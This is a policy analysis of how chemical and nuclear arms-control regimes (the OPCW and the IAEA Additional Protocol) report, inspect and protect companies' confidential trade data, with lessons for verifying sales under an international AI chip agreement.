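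Beijing's consent would be harder to get for a new arrangement than for one that was already running when the People's Republic took over China's seat. China might insist that reports from Taiwan go through Beijing, which Taiwan would almost certainly refuse. TSMC would also worry about Chinese inspectors reading its customers' orders, which are more valuable than a count of spent fuel rods. If the talks failed, the United States could still require TSMC to report as a condition of using American technology, and pass the figures to the international body. Inspectors would then depend on Washington for the production data they needed to check America's own declaration.

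## How chemical companies' data are handled under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an international body already receives sensitive data from private companies. The treaty bans chemical weapons, but many of the chemicals used to make them also go into inks, plastics and pesticides, so its 193 member states also report on their civilian chemical plants. Since 1997, companies have given figures to a national authority in their own country, which passes them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW almost never receives the names of ordinary customers.

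### From the plant to The Hague

The British national authority collects information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). British law requires these organisations to respond. They enter their figures in a secure database, and officials send the national declaration to the OPCW through its secure system. Officials submitted the 2024 figures on 18 March 2025, within the treaty's limit of 90 days after the end of the year.

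The treaty sorts the most dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules. A fourth class covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals and might be able to switch to making weapons. The rules for each are in the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, usually called the Verification Annex.

| Class | Who declares | Form of the figures | What the OPCW learns about buyers |
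|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as sarin | Government-approved facilities, but not laboratories making under 100 grams a year for research or medicine | Exact quantities | Recipient, quantity and purpose of each transfer between states |
| Schedule 2, such as thiodiglycol, used in inks and mustard gas | Sites with plants that make, process or consume more than 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Exact totals for the site | Type of domestic buyer, and countries of export |
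| Schedule 3, such as phosgene, used in plastics | Sites with plants that make more than 30 tonnes | A range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes | Only the purpose of production |
| Other organic chemicals | Sites that make more than 200 tonnes, or have a plant making more than 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | A range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes | Nothing |

Governments also report national totals for Schedules 2 and 3, with imports and exports broken down by country.

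The treaty therefore requires recipients' names for current sales only for Schedule 1 chemicals, which are handled in tiny quantities. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals for permitted purposes, and the sending and receiving governments must both notify the OPCW at least 30 days before nearly every transfer. Britain had one such transfer in 2025.

Two other rules come close to requiring customers' names. The declaration for a site that made Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals for weapons at any time since 1946 must include where they were delivered, if known. The Verification Annex also requires a government whose companies sell Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member state to get a certificate with the end users' names and addresses, but it doesn't require the government to send those names to the treaty organization in The Hague.

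Suppose a British plant makes 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol. It sells 20 tonnes to an ink maker in Leeds and 10 tonnes to a trader, and exports 20 tonnes to a customer in state Y. The plant declares the 50 tonnes produced and the 20 exported, and describes the sales as going to "other industry", a trader and state Y, without naming the ink maker. But the ink maker consumes more than the one-tonne threshold, so it has to declare its own site and how much it used. If the trader resells its 10 tonnes equally to ten small companies, none of them exceeds the threshold and the OPCW never learns of them.

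Schedule 2 plants also declare how much they expect to make in the coming year and when. A chip agreement would not have to require such forecasts from chipmakers.

### When two governments' totals differ

Each year the OPCW compares what exporting and importing states have declared, and writes to both if the difference is large enough. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) gives an example in which one state declares exports of 20 tonnes and its partner declares imports of 100. Each government sees only the discrepancies that involve it.

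Most of the causes of mismatched records in the handbook would also occur in chip sales. A shipment can leave in December and arrive in January. A trader and the end user may both report the same import, or a customs form may give the country that issued the invoice instead of the one that sent the goods. Chemicals also pass through free ports without entering the country's customs records. An inspector comparing chip exports would have to rule out these causes before suspecting anyone of cheating.

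When two governments' figures for shipments between them don't match, the OPCW leaves it to the governments to find the cause. Officials recheck their figures, go back to the companies, and then try to compare shipments with the other government. Some can't, because their law forbids them to share commercially confidential shipment details, though they may still be able to give an approximate arrival date or a port. Alternatively, they ask the exporter to contact its customer, who then reports to the customer's own national authority. This is roundabout, but the customer's name goes only to a government that already has power over the customer.

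National totals can also expose trade secrets. In one example, the handbook leaves out the figures for a commercial flame retardant made of two listed chemicals because the quantities would reveal the recipe.

### What inspectors may read at a plant

OPCW inspectors visit some of the declared sites to check the figures. The OPCW planned 200 such inspections worldwide in 2025, compared with 241 per year before the pandemic. Of the 200, 130 were for plants in the fourth class. Britain received five inspections that year, three at industrial sites and two at a defence laboratory, and its government reported no unresolved issues.

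Inspectors have the strongest claim to business records at Schedule 2 plants. The Verification Annex requires access to records "as appropriate" to show that nobody has diverted the chemical and that production matches the declaration. Delivery papers are relevant to diversion, so inspectors might well see customers' names in them. At Schedule 3 plants and plants making other organic chemicals, inspectors can read records only if the government agrees that this would help the inspection.

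| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before arrival | 48 hours | 120 hours |
| Normal maximum length | 96 hours | 24 hours |
| Access to records | Required, as appropriate | By agreement |
| Facility agreement | Normally | Only if the government asks |

A facility agreement is a contract between the OPCW and the government about one plant. It specifies which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may use and where confidential papers stay. The company and its government can therefore settle most disputes before a team arrives. The treaty also limits the burden by capping routine inspections at two a year per site under any one class. A state with 100 sites in the last two classes can receive at most eight a year across all those sites.

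Without such an agreement, governments can use managed access to hide things unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* lists some methods: removing sensitive papers from offices, covering equipment, logging off computers, or letting inspectors choose a sample of buildings at random. The government must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that what it has hidden is harmless.

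This works well in a chemical plant, where an inspector can take a sample from a pipe without seeing the order book. It would be harder in a chipmaker's sales office, where the sensitive papers are what the inspector needs to check. Random selection should work better there, because an inspector could choose 50 invoices at random from a numbered list and read only those.

### Rules for keeping the data secret

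The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, or Confidentiality Annex, allows the OPCW to request only the minimum information it needs and bars inspectors from recording unrelated things they happen to see. Information is confidential if the state that supplied it designates it as confidential. The director-general can also classify information if a leak could reasonably be expected to cause damage.

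A state that supplies information under the Convention classifies it as restricted, protected or highly protected. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of confidential business information*, US policy is to mark all facility information in declarations as "protected", and what inspectors learn on site as either "protected" or "highly protected". An official therefore chooses the level for the company. The OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008) lists damage to a commercial firm among the factors to consider. However, the OPCW warns that a "highly protected" label has legal consequences in some countries that make it hard to compare trade figures.

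Inside the OPCW, staff see confidential information only if their work requires it. As far as practical, the files don't identify the plant directly, and some documents never leave the site. A government gets at least 30 days' notice before a new employee receives clearance to see its data. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The annex also forbids them to disclose confidential information at any time after their duties end.

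Other member states can also get some of the data. If a state asks about Schedule 2 sites, the OPCW gives it their names, owners, addresses, main activities and the chemicals involved, but not their production capacity or the amounts they made. The recipient has to respect the data's classification, but whether it can punish a leak depends on its own law. The OPCW (2025) counted 127 states with full legal protection for confidential information and nine with partial protection, which leaves 57 members with no such law on record. A chipmaker would presumably want the treaty to withhold its data from states without such a law.

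### Breaches and the Confidentiality Commission

If a state alleges a leak, the director-general must investigate promptly. Staff who broke the rules face discipline, and in serious cases the director-general can waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. The OPCW itself isn't liable for what its staff reveal. A Confidentiality Commission appointed by the member states considers disputes between a state and the organisation. The annex gives companies no right to bring a case, so a company has to persuade its government to complain. The commission seems never to have had to settle a dispute.

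In the best-known breach, which did not involve industry, an internal assessment of an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, became public in 2019. Outside investigators concluded that two former inspectors had violated their duty of confidentiality, and the director-general announced the findings in February 2020. The two had disagreed with the OPCW's official conclusions, and their supporters consider them whistle-blowers. The case shows that the OPCW will investigate its own people but has little power over those who have already left.

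Outsiders are also a threat. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network, and expelled them. A database of worldwide chip sales would be at least as attractive a target.

There appears to be no publicly known case of a chemical company's trade secrets leaking from the OPCW. After almost 30 years of declarations, this is encouraging but not conclusive, because a company may not find out how a rival learned its secret, and governments have little reason to publicise such a leak.

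### How the industry came to support inspections

Chemical companies had plenty of time to influence these rules. In 1984 the United States proposed a treaty that included very intrusive inspections at short notice. This alarmed many American manufacturers. The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), which represented most large US producers, began working closely with the negotiators, as did industry groups in Europe and Japan. These groups helped work out what plants should declare, which records inspectors could use and how to protect secrets.

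From the late 1980s, more than a dozen governments held trial inspections, mostly at working chemical plants. The United States held one in West Virginia in 1989. Companies learned what inspectors would ask for, and negotiators learned how much they could check from ordinary plant records. Britain also practised surprise inspections at its own military sites, and this experience strongly influenced managed access. AI companies and governments could run similar trials with old sales files long before governments agree on a treaty.

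The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) supported the finished treaty and then lobbied the US Senate to approve it. Its member companies didn't want to be associated with poison gas, particularly after Iraq had used Western chemicals to make weapons. They also wanted to protect their exports, because from April 2000 the treaty would bar participating countries from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. The CMA estimated that staying out could put up to $600 million a year in American exports at risk. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, days before it took effect.

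Chipmakers would have less reason to support an agreement than chemical companies did. The chemical treaty banned weapons that the companies weren't selling and left their ordinary business largely intact, whereas a limit on AI chips could reduce sales of Nvidia's main product. A ban on selling to non-members would still give chipmakers a reason to want their own country to join, but that reason would be weaker for a company that expected the agreement to shrink the whole market.

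### The American law as a model

Congress passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* a year and a half after the Senate vote. The act deals with several problems that a chip treaty would raise under American law, and much of its wording could be reused with little change.

Section 6713, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, protects trade secrets and other confidential commercial information, which it defines to include "any commercial sale, shipment, or use of a chemical". If Congress replaced "chemical" with "AI chip", a vendor's sales records would be protected without a dispute over whether each customer's name was a trade secret.

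Section 6744, the U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* provision for the treaty, then bars the government from releasing this information under the Freedom of Information Act. An official who knowingly discloses it without authority can go to prison for up to five years, compared with one year under the Trade Secrets Act. The section has four exceptions:

- **The OPCW and other member states.** Officials must provide the information that the treaty requires, subject to the Confidentiality Annex. Export control law has no equivalent sentence for a chip inspector.
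- **Congress.** A committee with jurisdiction can get it if the chair or senior minority member asks in writing.
- **Law enforcement.** Federal agencies can receive it to enforce the act "or any other law".
- **The national interest.** The government can disclose it, normally after giving the company 30 days' notice and hearing any objections.

A chip statute should probably not copy the exception for law enforcement, because "any other law" includes antitrust law.

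The act also requires officials to ask for the owner's consent before inspecting a plant, and to get a warrant if the owner refuses. For a routine inspection, they need an administrative warrant, which doesn't require suspicion of a crime. For a challenge inspection, which another member state requests because it suspects a violation, they need a criminal warrant based on probable cause. The treaty allows for this because it lets a government take account of constitutional limits on searches when providing access, as long as it doesn't use them to hide a violation.

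A related section, 6712, bars the government from requiring anyone to give up a constitutional right as a condition of a contract or benefit. If Congress copied this into a chip law, the Commerce Department couldn't require a chipmaker to waive its right to a warrant in return for an export licence. The section might also cast doubt on licence terms that required a company to give up compensation for a leak.

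Other parts of the act are a worse model for a chip law. The act lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it bars inspectors' samples from leaving the country for analysis. Critics warned that other governments could copy these exceptions. If China wrote the same national security exception into a chip law, it could refuse to show inspectors the records of any sale to its military.

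### Who pays for a leak

American companies can claim compensation from their own government if an international inspector reveals their secrets. Under section 6713, a court treats an inspector's action under the treaty as an action by the United States for a public purpose. The government therefore can't avoid paying for a taking just because it doesn't employ the inspector, and it can't claim sovereign immunity either.

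Suppose Congress passed the same rule for chips, and an inspector leaked a price that cost a designer $8 million. The claim would go roughly as follows:

1. The designer notifies the US national authority at least a year before filing its claim in the Court of Federal Claims. During that year, American diplomats try to obtain redress.
2. In court, the designer presents initial evidence that an inspector revealed or took its information without authorisation.
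3. If the evidence is sufficient, the government has to disprove the claim. This shift matters because the designer can't easily investigate an international body.
4. If the designer wins, the US Treasury pays, and the government tries to recover the money from those responsible.

As a last step, the act calls for sanctions of at least ten years on the inspector and on any foreign company that knowingly helped with the leak. A foreign government that knowingly helped faces at least five years of sanctions, unless the president waives them for national security reasons. The inspector can also lose the right to enter the United States.

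This should reassure American chipmakers more than a promise from an international body that can't be held liable. It wouldn't help a foundry in Taiwan or a reseller in Malaysia unless their governments passed similar laws. The threat of sanctions might also discourage good candidates from becoming inspectors, although no reported case seems to have tested this part of the act.

### Three years late

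The treaty required the first industry declarations within 30 days of taking effect, which for the United States meant by the end of May 1997. Congress didn't pass the implementing act until October 1998. President Clinton assigned responsibilities to the departments in June 1999, and by that July the Commerce Department had only proposed its reporting rules, according to the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* (1999). The OPCW received the American industry declaration in spring 2000, about three years late.

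During the three-year delay, inspectors were already visiting chemical plants in other countries, and some of those countries' governments complained that American competitors were avoiding inspection. Chemical companies had supported the treaty and had little to do with the delay. A similar delay would do more harm to a chip agreement, because three years is long enough for a new generation of accelerators to replace the one that the declarations were supposed to count. Governments could avoid this by passing the reporting law before the treaty takes effect.

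### Plants and buyers

Chemical declarations centre on plants because inspectors mainly want to know what a plant is making. A chip inspector already knows what the foundry makes and wants to find out who has the chips. Chemicals also get used up, whereas an accelerator from 2022 may still be running, so a year's trade figures are a much poorer guide to a country's stock of chips than to its stock of chemicals.

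Parts of the chemical system would still work well for chips. The MIRI draft's register of large clusters resembles the rule that required the ink maker to declare itself. If every exporting government reported its total shipments to state X, the inspector could do most of the subtraction described in the first section without any customer names.

If 20,000 chips were missing, the inspector could also ask the exporting governments to check the buyers' names in their own files for any that state X hadn't declared. Those governments could share what they found only if their secrecy laws allowed it, and not all countries in the chemical treaty have laws that allow such sharing.

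This method is weakest for domestic sales, such as Huawei's to Chinese cloud companies, because no second government has a record of them. An equivalent of the Schedule 2 declaration would show only that the chips went to "other industry". The chemical treaty relies on buyers to declare themselves, but a chip buyer with a secret data centre wouldn't do so.

Schedule 1 is the treaty's only real precedent for naming buyers. Governments accepted that requirement for chemicals that have almost no use except as weapons, and that are transferred in such small amounts that Britain reports a single transfer in a year. Chip vendors would have a much stronger objection to naming buyers, because they sell millions of accelerators, nearly all for lawful purposes. A chip agreement could perhaps require recipients' names only for very large orders, such as the 8,000 accelerators for state X, and national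 totals for the rest. But a buyer could then avoid being named by splitting its order among several vendors, much as the thiodiglycol trader's ten customers each stayed below the threshold.

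## How nuclear suppliers' data are handled under the IAEA Additional Protocol

Under the Additional Protocol, which supplements a state's nuclear inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the state reports its companies' exports of listed nuclear equipment and usually names the company that will use the equipment. The list includes ordinary reactor parts such as coolant pumps, so the protocol is a closer precedent for chips than the chemical treaty's rule on naming recipients.

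### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before the 1990s, the IAEA mainly checked the nuclear material that states had declared. Iraq accepted these inspections while secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at the same research centre that inspectors visited. The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that Iraq's near success drove governments to strengthen the inspection system greatly.

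Iraq had bought much of the equipment for its nuclear programme abroad, so export data might have revealed the programme earlier. In February 1993, the IAEA's Board of Governors agreed on a list of equipment whose exports states would report voluntarily. According to the IAEA, its staff were still consulting governments about a second discussion draft of a binding version in March 1996. The Board approved the final text, the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), in May 1997.

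Baker finds no known major failure of inspections under the protocol, whereas the older system repeatedly missed secret facilities. This is encouraging, but some failures could have gone undetected, and some of the states that worry inspectors most have never joined.

### What a government reports about its manufacturers

Under Article 2.a.(iv), a government must describe the scale of operations at each place that carries out any of 15 listed activities, such as making centrifuge parts, reactor control rods or very pure graphite. It must submit the first report within 180 days after the protocol takes effect and update it by 15 May each year.

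The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) includes sample forms for an imaginary country called Ruritania. One entry concerns Specialty Metals Co., which can make about 1,000 tonnes of nuclear-grade graphite a year and is running at about 60 percent of capacity. All but about 10 tonnes of its output went to non-nuclear uses. The entry gives the company's address but doesn't name any of its customers.

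A similar entry for foundries would help with domestic sales, where the chemical treaty's method is weakest. If a country's foundries make 600,000 accelerators in a year and its trading partners confirm that 100,000 went abroad, the other 500,000 must have stayed in the country, whoever bought them.

The figures would have to be more exact than the one for graphite. If a country could make a million accelerators a year, "about 60 percent" of capacity could mean anything from 550,000 to 650,000, a range five times as large as the gap of 20,000 chips in state X. The inspector would also rely on the government for the production figure, the one a cheating government would most want to change.

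### One line per shipment

Article 2.a.(ix) covers exports of items on a second, longer list. For each export, the government reports the item's identity, the quantity, the date and the location of intended use in the receiving state. These reports are due within 60 days of the end of each quarter.

The binding text doesn't mention the customer's name. The request for it comes from the IAEA's optional guidelines, which nearly all states that had filed declarations before 2004 followed. The table compares one of the agency's sample entries with a possible entry for the 8,000 accelerators.

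| Field | Sample entry for lasers | Possible entry for accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Type of laser, maker's name and address, serial numbers | Model, designer, serial numbers |
| Quantity | 3 | 8,000 |
| Location of intended use | Lasers Limited, with its address in "Exportania" | Operator's name and the data centre's address in state X |
| Export date | 15 May 2001 | Date of shipment |

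The form has no columns for price, contract terms, or intermediary distributors and resellers. One line can cover any number of identical items going to the same place, so a large chip order wouldn't create much paperwork.

The accelerators would probably need more than one report, because they stop at a server factory in Malaysia on the way to state X. The United States might name the factory as the place of use, and Malaysia would then report the finished servers when they left. This works only if Malaysia has joined the agreement and the list includes servers as well as chips.

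The government files the report, so the company has no direct dealings with the IAEA and should have few problems with its confidentiality clauses.

Governments report exports of most listed equipment in any quantity. They report graphite only once they have sent more than 30 tonnes to one country in 12 months. Because the threshold applies to the receiving country as a whole, buyers there can't avoid a report by splitting a large order among themselves, as the thiodiglycol trader's customers could under the chemical treaty. They could still avoid one by buying from several exporting countries and staying under the limit in each.

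The IAEA can also ask the importing state to confirm an export. It sends the state the exporter's description of the goods, the quantity and the intended location, and the state has 60 days to give the arrival date or answer "not received". In the agency's example, Ruritania confirms the arrival of 24 control rods, identified by number. If state X answered "not received" for the 8,000 accelerators, the inspector would know which shipment to investigate, whereas a comparison of annual totals would show only that some chips were missing.

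These requests have a cost. If state X is hiding the data centre, the request tells its government which shipment has attracted attention.

The reports are also slow. A government can wait until 30 May to report a shipment made on 1 January. If the IAEA asked for confirmation the same day, the answer would be due on 29 July, almost seven months after the shipment. The same deadlines for chips would be acceptable for a yearly count but far too slow to stop a prohibited training run.

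### Who can read the shipping papers

Under Article 4, the IAEA "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" what states declare in these reports. If a report looks wrong or incomplete, the agency normally has to let the government explain first. It can then visit certain places with at least 24 hours' notice, where Article 6 allows inspectors to examine "safeguards relevant production and shipping records".

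These places include the declared manufacturing sites and the locations where an importing state has confirmed a delivery. They don't seem to include the offices of companies that only traded or exported the goods. A chip inspector with the same powers could read shipping papers at a foundry or a data centre but not at a reseller, which may have the only reliable record of the customer.

Article 7 lets a government ask for managed access to protect commercially sensitive information. It can identify the places concerned in advance, in its declaration. The arrangements must not prevent inspectors from answering the question they came to resolve. So a company could cover its price list, but its government couldn't use managed access to withhold the only delivery note that would explain a discrepancy.

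The IAEA's duty of secrecy is older than the protocol. Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, the 1972 model for inspection agreements, requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may not publish what it learns or pass it to any state, organisation or person. The main exception lets the agency share specific information with the Board of Governors and with staff who need it for their work.

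Article 15 of the protocol requires the IAEA to maintain "a stringent regime" against disclosure, with rules on handling information, staff employment and alleged breaches. The IAEA's Board of Governors approves these rules and reviews them periodically, whereas the OPCW's basic confidentiality rules are part of the Chemical Weapons Convention itself. The IAEA can therefore update its rules more easily, but the protocol's text gives companies fewer guarantees.

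The exception for the Board is probably the weakest point. Confidential reports to the Board about Iran's nuclear programme regularly reach journalists within hours. These reports contain the agency's findings, not suppliers' shipment lists, but a chip agreement should still let its governing body see conclusions without customers' names.

Asking a state to confirm an import is also hard to reconcile with a ban on telling any state what the agency has learned. Article 1 settles this by giving the protocol priority over the older agreement. Negotiators of a chip agreement could avoid the conflict by listing confirmation requests as an exception to the secrecy rule.

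### What an American company files

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security collects most of the private companies' reports. It already runs the export controls on AI chips, so a chip agreement might not need a new office. The Department of Commerce's *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2017) sets these deadlines:

| What happens | When the company must report |
|---|---|
| It starts a listed manufacturing activity, or its earlier report needs updating | By 31 January of the following year |
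| The IAEA wants confirmation of an import | Within 30 days of the bureau's notice |
| The IAEA wants a declaration clarified | Within 15 days of the bureau's notice |
| It discovers an error in its latest report | Within 30 days |

Companies that export listed equipment report their shipments each quarter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses most of these exports.

The U.S. Code's *Protection of confidentiality of information* (2021) exempts everything the government receives under the protocol from the Freedom of Information Act, so a company doesn't have to prove that anything in its report is a trade secret. This is simpler than the chemical weapons statute, under which the information has to fit a definition. But the nuclear statute appears to lack the chemical statute's right to compensation when an inspector leaks a secret.

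If the IAEA asks to visit, the bureau needs the company's consent or an administrative warrant, as for routine chemical inspections. American officials accompany the inspectors throughout. By default, inspectors can't see:

- financial data, other than production data
- sales and marketing data, other than shipment data
- pricing, personnel and patent data
- most research data
- records that the company keeps to comply with environmental or workplace safety rules

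The leader of the American team can make an exception after hearing from the company, but only if the records are appropriate and necessary for the purpose of the visit. Inspectors also need the team's consent to take any document away.

A chip inspector would want almost exactly this division, which lets inspectors see shipment data but not prices. A US regulation has included it since 2008, so the Commerce Department could hardly claim that separating the two is impractical.

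The Department of Commerce also excludes employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the two federal workplace safety agencies from the team, so a company can let inspectors in without worrying that an official will notice an unrelated violation. A chip regulation could exclude antitrust officials in the same way.

The United States may withhold anything of direct national security significance from its declaration and from inspectors. The U.S. Code separately protects classified information. This exclusion does limited damage to nuclear inspections because the United States openly has nuclear weapons, and inspectors mainly look for them in countries that have promised not to build any. The same exclusion would be much more harmful in a chip agreement, because the United States and China own many of the chips that inspectors would want to count.

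The American rules also took a long time. The United States signed its protocol in June 1998, but Congress didn't pass the implementing act until December 2006. The regulations followed in October 2008, and companies had to file their first reports by 1 December, more than ten years after the signature. The delay under the chemical treaty was three years.

### Asking Iraq's suppliers

The protocol's reports cover only listed items. In Iraq, inspectors also needed to know about sales that nobody had reported at the time.

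After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. The IAEA and a UN special commission had to find out what Iraq had bought, and Iraqi officials had good reason to understate their purchases. In September 1991, inspectors in Baghdad found papers about the nuclear programme. When they refused to give the papers back, Iraq held them in a car park for four days.

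Inspectors used captured papers and Iraq's own statements to identify suppliers. They then asked the suppliers' governments, and sometimes the companies themselves, what Iraq had ordered and received. In return, they kept the companies' names out of their public reports. Few details of individual answers are public, so it is hard to tell how many companies cooperated fully.

This promise of confidentiality protected suppliers from publicity, but their own governments could still prosecute them. In 1999, a German court convicted Karl-Heinz Schaab, an engineer who had sold Iraq secret centrifuge designs. A chip reseller that had knowingly supplied smugglers would also risk prosecution, so a promise of confidentiality would mostly encourage sellers that had been careless or deceived to cooperate.

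Keeping suppliers' names confidential also depended on everyone else who had them. In December 2002, Iraq gave the UN a declaration of about 12,000 pages that identified many suppliers. Inspectors removed the names from the copies for the Security Council's ten elected members, while the five permanent members received the full text. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, argued that companies were useful sources and would be reluctant to help if inspectors exposed them. The German newspaper Die Tageszeitung published the names of German suppliers that month. Iraq and five governments had complete copies by then, so the leak didn't necessarily come from the inspectors.

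Until 1996, inspectors had to rely on questions about old sales. That year, Security Council Resolution 1051 required both Iraq and the exporting governments to notify a joint unit of the IAEA and the special commission about sales of listed goods with possible weapons uses. The inspectors had to treat the notices as confidential. If one government reported a sale and the other didn't, the unit had a specific transaction to investigate.

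A chip inspector who found 20,000 accelerators missing could do the same by asking a few dozen vendors about one country instead of collecting every vendor's worldwide list. But the inspectors in Iraq had the Security Council's backing, and Iraq had just lost a war. The United States and China can both veto Council resolutions, so neither would have to accept such an investigation unless it had agreed to one in a treaty.

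### Purchase enquiries that sellers turn down

In 2003, Libya admitted to a secret nuclear weapons programme that had bought equipment through an international smuggling network. The IAEA had seen weak signs of it but hadn't understood whether they were important. Tarvainen (2009) explains in *Unfair Trade* that governments' declarations don't contain the data needed to trace such networks. A government may not know what passes through its free-trade zones, and it won't declare its own secret programme.

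The IAEA created a unit to analyse nuclear trade in November 2004. In 2006 it launched a procurement outreach programme, which invites governments and companies to share information voluntarily. The most distinctive information is about enquiries that companies receive but don't fulfil. Buyers for a secret nuclear programme have to get some equipment on the open market, and may ask several honest sellers before they find one that doesn't check, leaving each seller that refuses with a record of who tried to buy what.

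By the end of 2007, the IAEA had contacted about 20 states. When Tarvainen wrote, several were providing information on refused exports and unfulfilled enquiries, which the agency had agreed to keep highly confidential. He describes no case in which an enquiry led inspectors to a secret programme. Without a published example, it is hard to know how useful the information is, though the agency might well keep such a success quiet.

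The programme depends on voluntary cooperation. IAEA staff wanted the Board to ask every member state to volunteer information on exports, refusals and enquiries, including relevant information from commercial suppliers, but the committee that considered the proposal couldn't agree on any specific recommendations. Governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinate their nuclear export controls, tell each other when they refuse an export, but the agency didn't regularly receive those reports.

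For chipmakers, unfulfilled enquiries would be easier to share than sales records because the enquirer isn't a customer yet and often hasn't signed a confidentiality agreement. Reporting a suspicious enquiry also doesn't reveal what an existing customer bought, which was TSMC's main concern in 2021. American sellers already have to investigate warning signs before exporting, so many of them should have the information on file. A seller in Europe would still need a legal basis for sharing the enquirer's name.

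An inspector couldn't use reports of refused orders to count chips, since no chips move when an order is refused. If one buyer asked ten sellers for the same 8,000 accelerators, the reports would appear to show demand for 80,000. A seller that helps smugglers also wouldn't report the order. The reports would be most useful for deciding which resellers and countries to examine first.

### Gaps in the nuclear rules

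The protocol binds only states that have brought it into force, a little over 140 by 2025. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt are among those that haven't. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in February 2021, when inspectors particularly wanted the information. A chip agreement also couldn't bind states that don't join.

Duties under the protocol differ between states. Most states have to accept every measure in the model, but the five recognised nuclear-weapon states choose which ones apply to them. In the British version (UK government, 2024), the duty to describe manufacturing applies only to activities linked to the fuel cycle in a state without nuclear weapons. India, which has nuclear weapons but never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiated its own version. The IAEA (2009) based that draft on the model provisions India had agreed to, which cover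 certain information, the appointment of inspectors and their visas, and communications.

Such exceptions would be harder to justify for chips. If the leading chip-producing countries could choose their own duties, the inspector would have detailed records from countries that buy a few thousand accelerators and very little from the countries that make them.

The export reports also don't cover sales within a country, and sometimes within a group of countries. The European Union's *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (1999), to which other member states are also party, covers exports "out of the Community", which excludes a shipment from Germany to France. If the EU joined a chip agreement on the same terms, a German reseller's sale of 8,000 accelerators to a French data centre wouldn't appear in any export report.

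Keeping the equipment list current would be another difficulty. The IAEA's Board can amend both of the protocol's lists on the advice of an expert group, and a change takes effect after four months without new ratifications. In principle, that is fast enough for chips, but the Board appears never to have used this power, even though the Nuclear Suppliers Group has revised its own control list several times. An old list still covers most reactor pumps because they change slowly, but a list of chip models from 1997, or even from 2022, would miss nearly everything bought for a new data centre today. A chip agreement would therefore do better to define accelerators by their performance.

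## Ways to check sales without handing over the full customer list

Chemical and nuclear inspectors work without complete customer lists, and a chip inspector could too. To explain the 20,000 accelerators missing from state X's declaration, the inspector needs a reliable total and then only the names of the buyers who have those chips. Five designs would provide the total, the names or both, while leaving most of the sales file with the vendor or its government.

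### National totals

The simplest design resembles the chemical trade declarations:

1. Each vendor reports the model, quantity, date and destination of its shipments to its own national authority.
2. The authority adds up the shipments to each country.
3. It sends the international body one figure per model and destination.
4. The inspector adds the figures from all exporting states and compares the sum with state X's declaration.

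To avoid double counting, only the last country that chips leave before reaching state X should list them under state X. For chips in servers built in Malaysia, that country is Malaysia.

Suppose the United States reports exporting 250,000 accelerators to state X, Malaysia 150,000 and Taiwan 60,000. The inspector sees the total of 460,000 and, after the usual subtractions, finds a gap of 20,000, without learning any buyer's name. If state X also had to declare its imports by country and reported only 130,000 from Malaysia, the inspector would know which government to ask. A state that cheated more carefully would declare all its imports correctly and falsely report some chips as scrapped.

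This design costs little because governments already collect most of the data, but the totals are accurate only if the recorded destinations are. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) discusses a Commerce Department audit that found US regulators weren't consistently verifying where controlled exports to China end up.

### Sixty chips, with the prices covered

An inspector can also read original records at the vendor's office. The vendor finalizes a numbered list of every accelerator it shipped to state X, and the inspector draws numbers at random. For each accelerator drawn, staff fetch the invoice, shipping paper and delivery receipt, and cover up the prices and the names of individuals. The inspector reads the rest there, compares the consignee and address with state X's register, and takes away only notes on mismatches.

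Neither the chipmaker nor the inspectors should control which invoices are checked. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests using publicly available random number generators to choose which missile silos a state must show to be empty. The same method would work for selecting invoices.

A small sample can reveal a lot. If 5 percent of the entries are false, one random check has a 0.95 chance of missing them, and 60 checks all miss with probability 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 0.05. The chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore:

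1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 95 percent

| Share of false entries | Chance that 60 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

Sixty checks work about as well on a list of 400,000 entries as on one of 4,000. But the calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every false entry. If forged papers fool the inspector half the time, the 95 percent in the first row falls to 78 percent.

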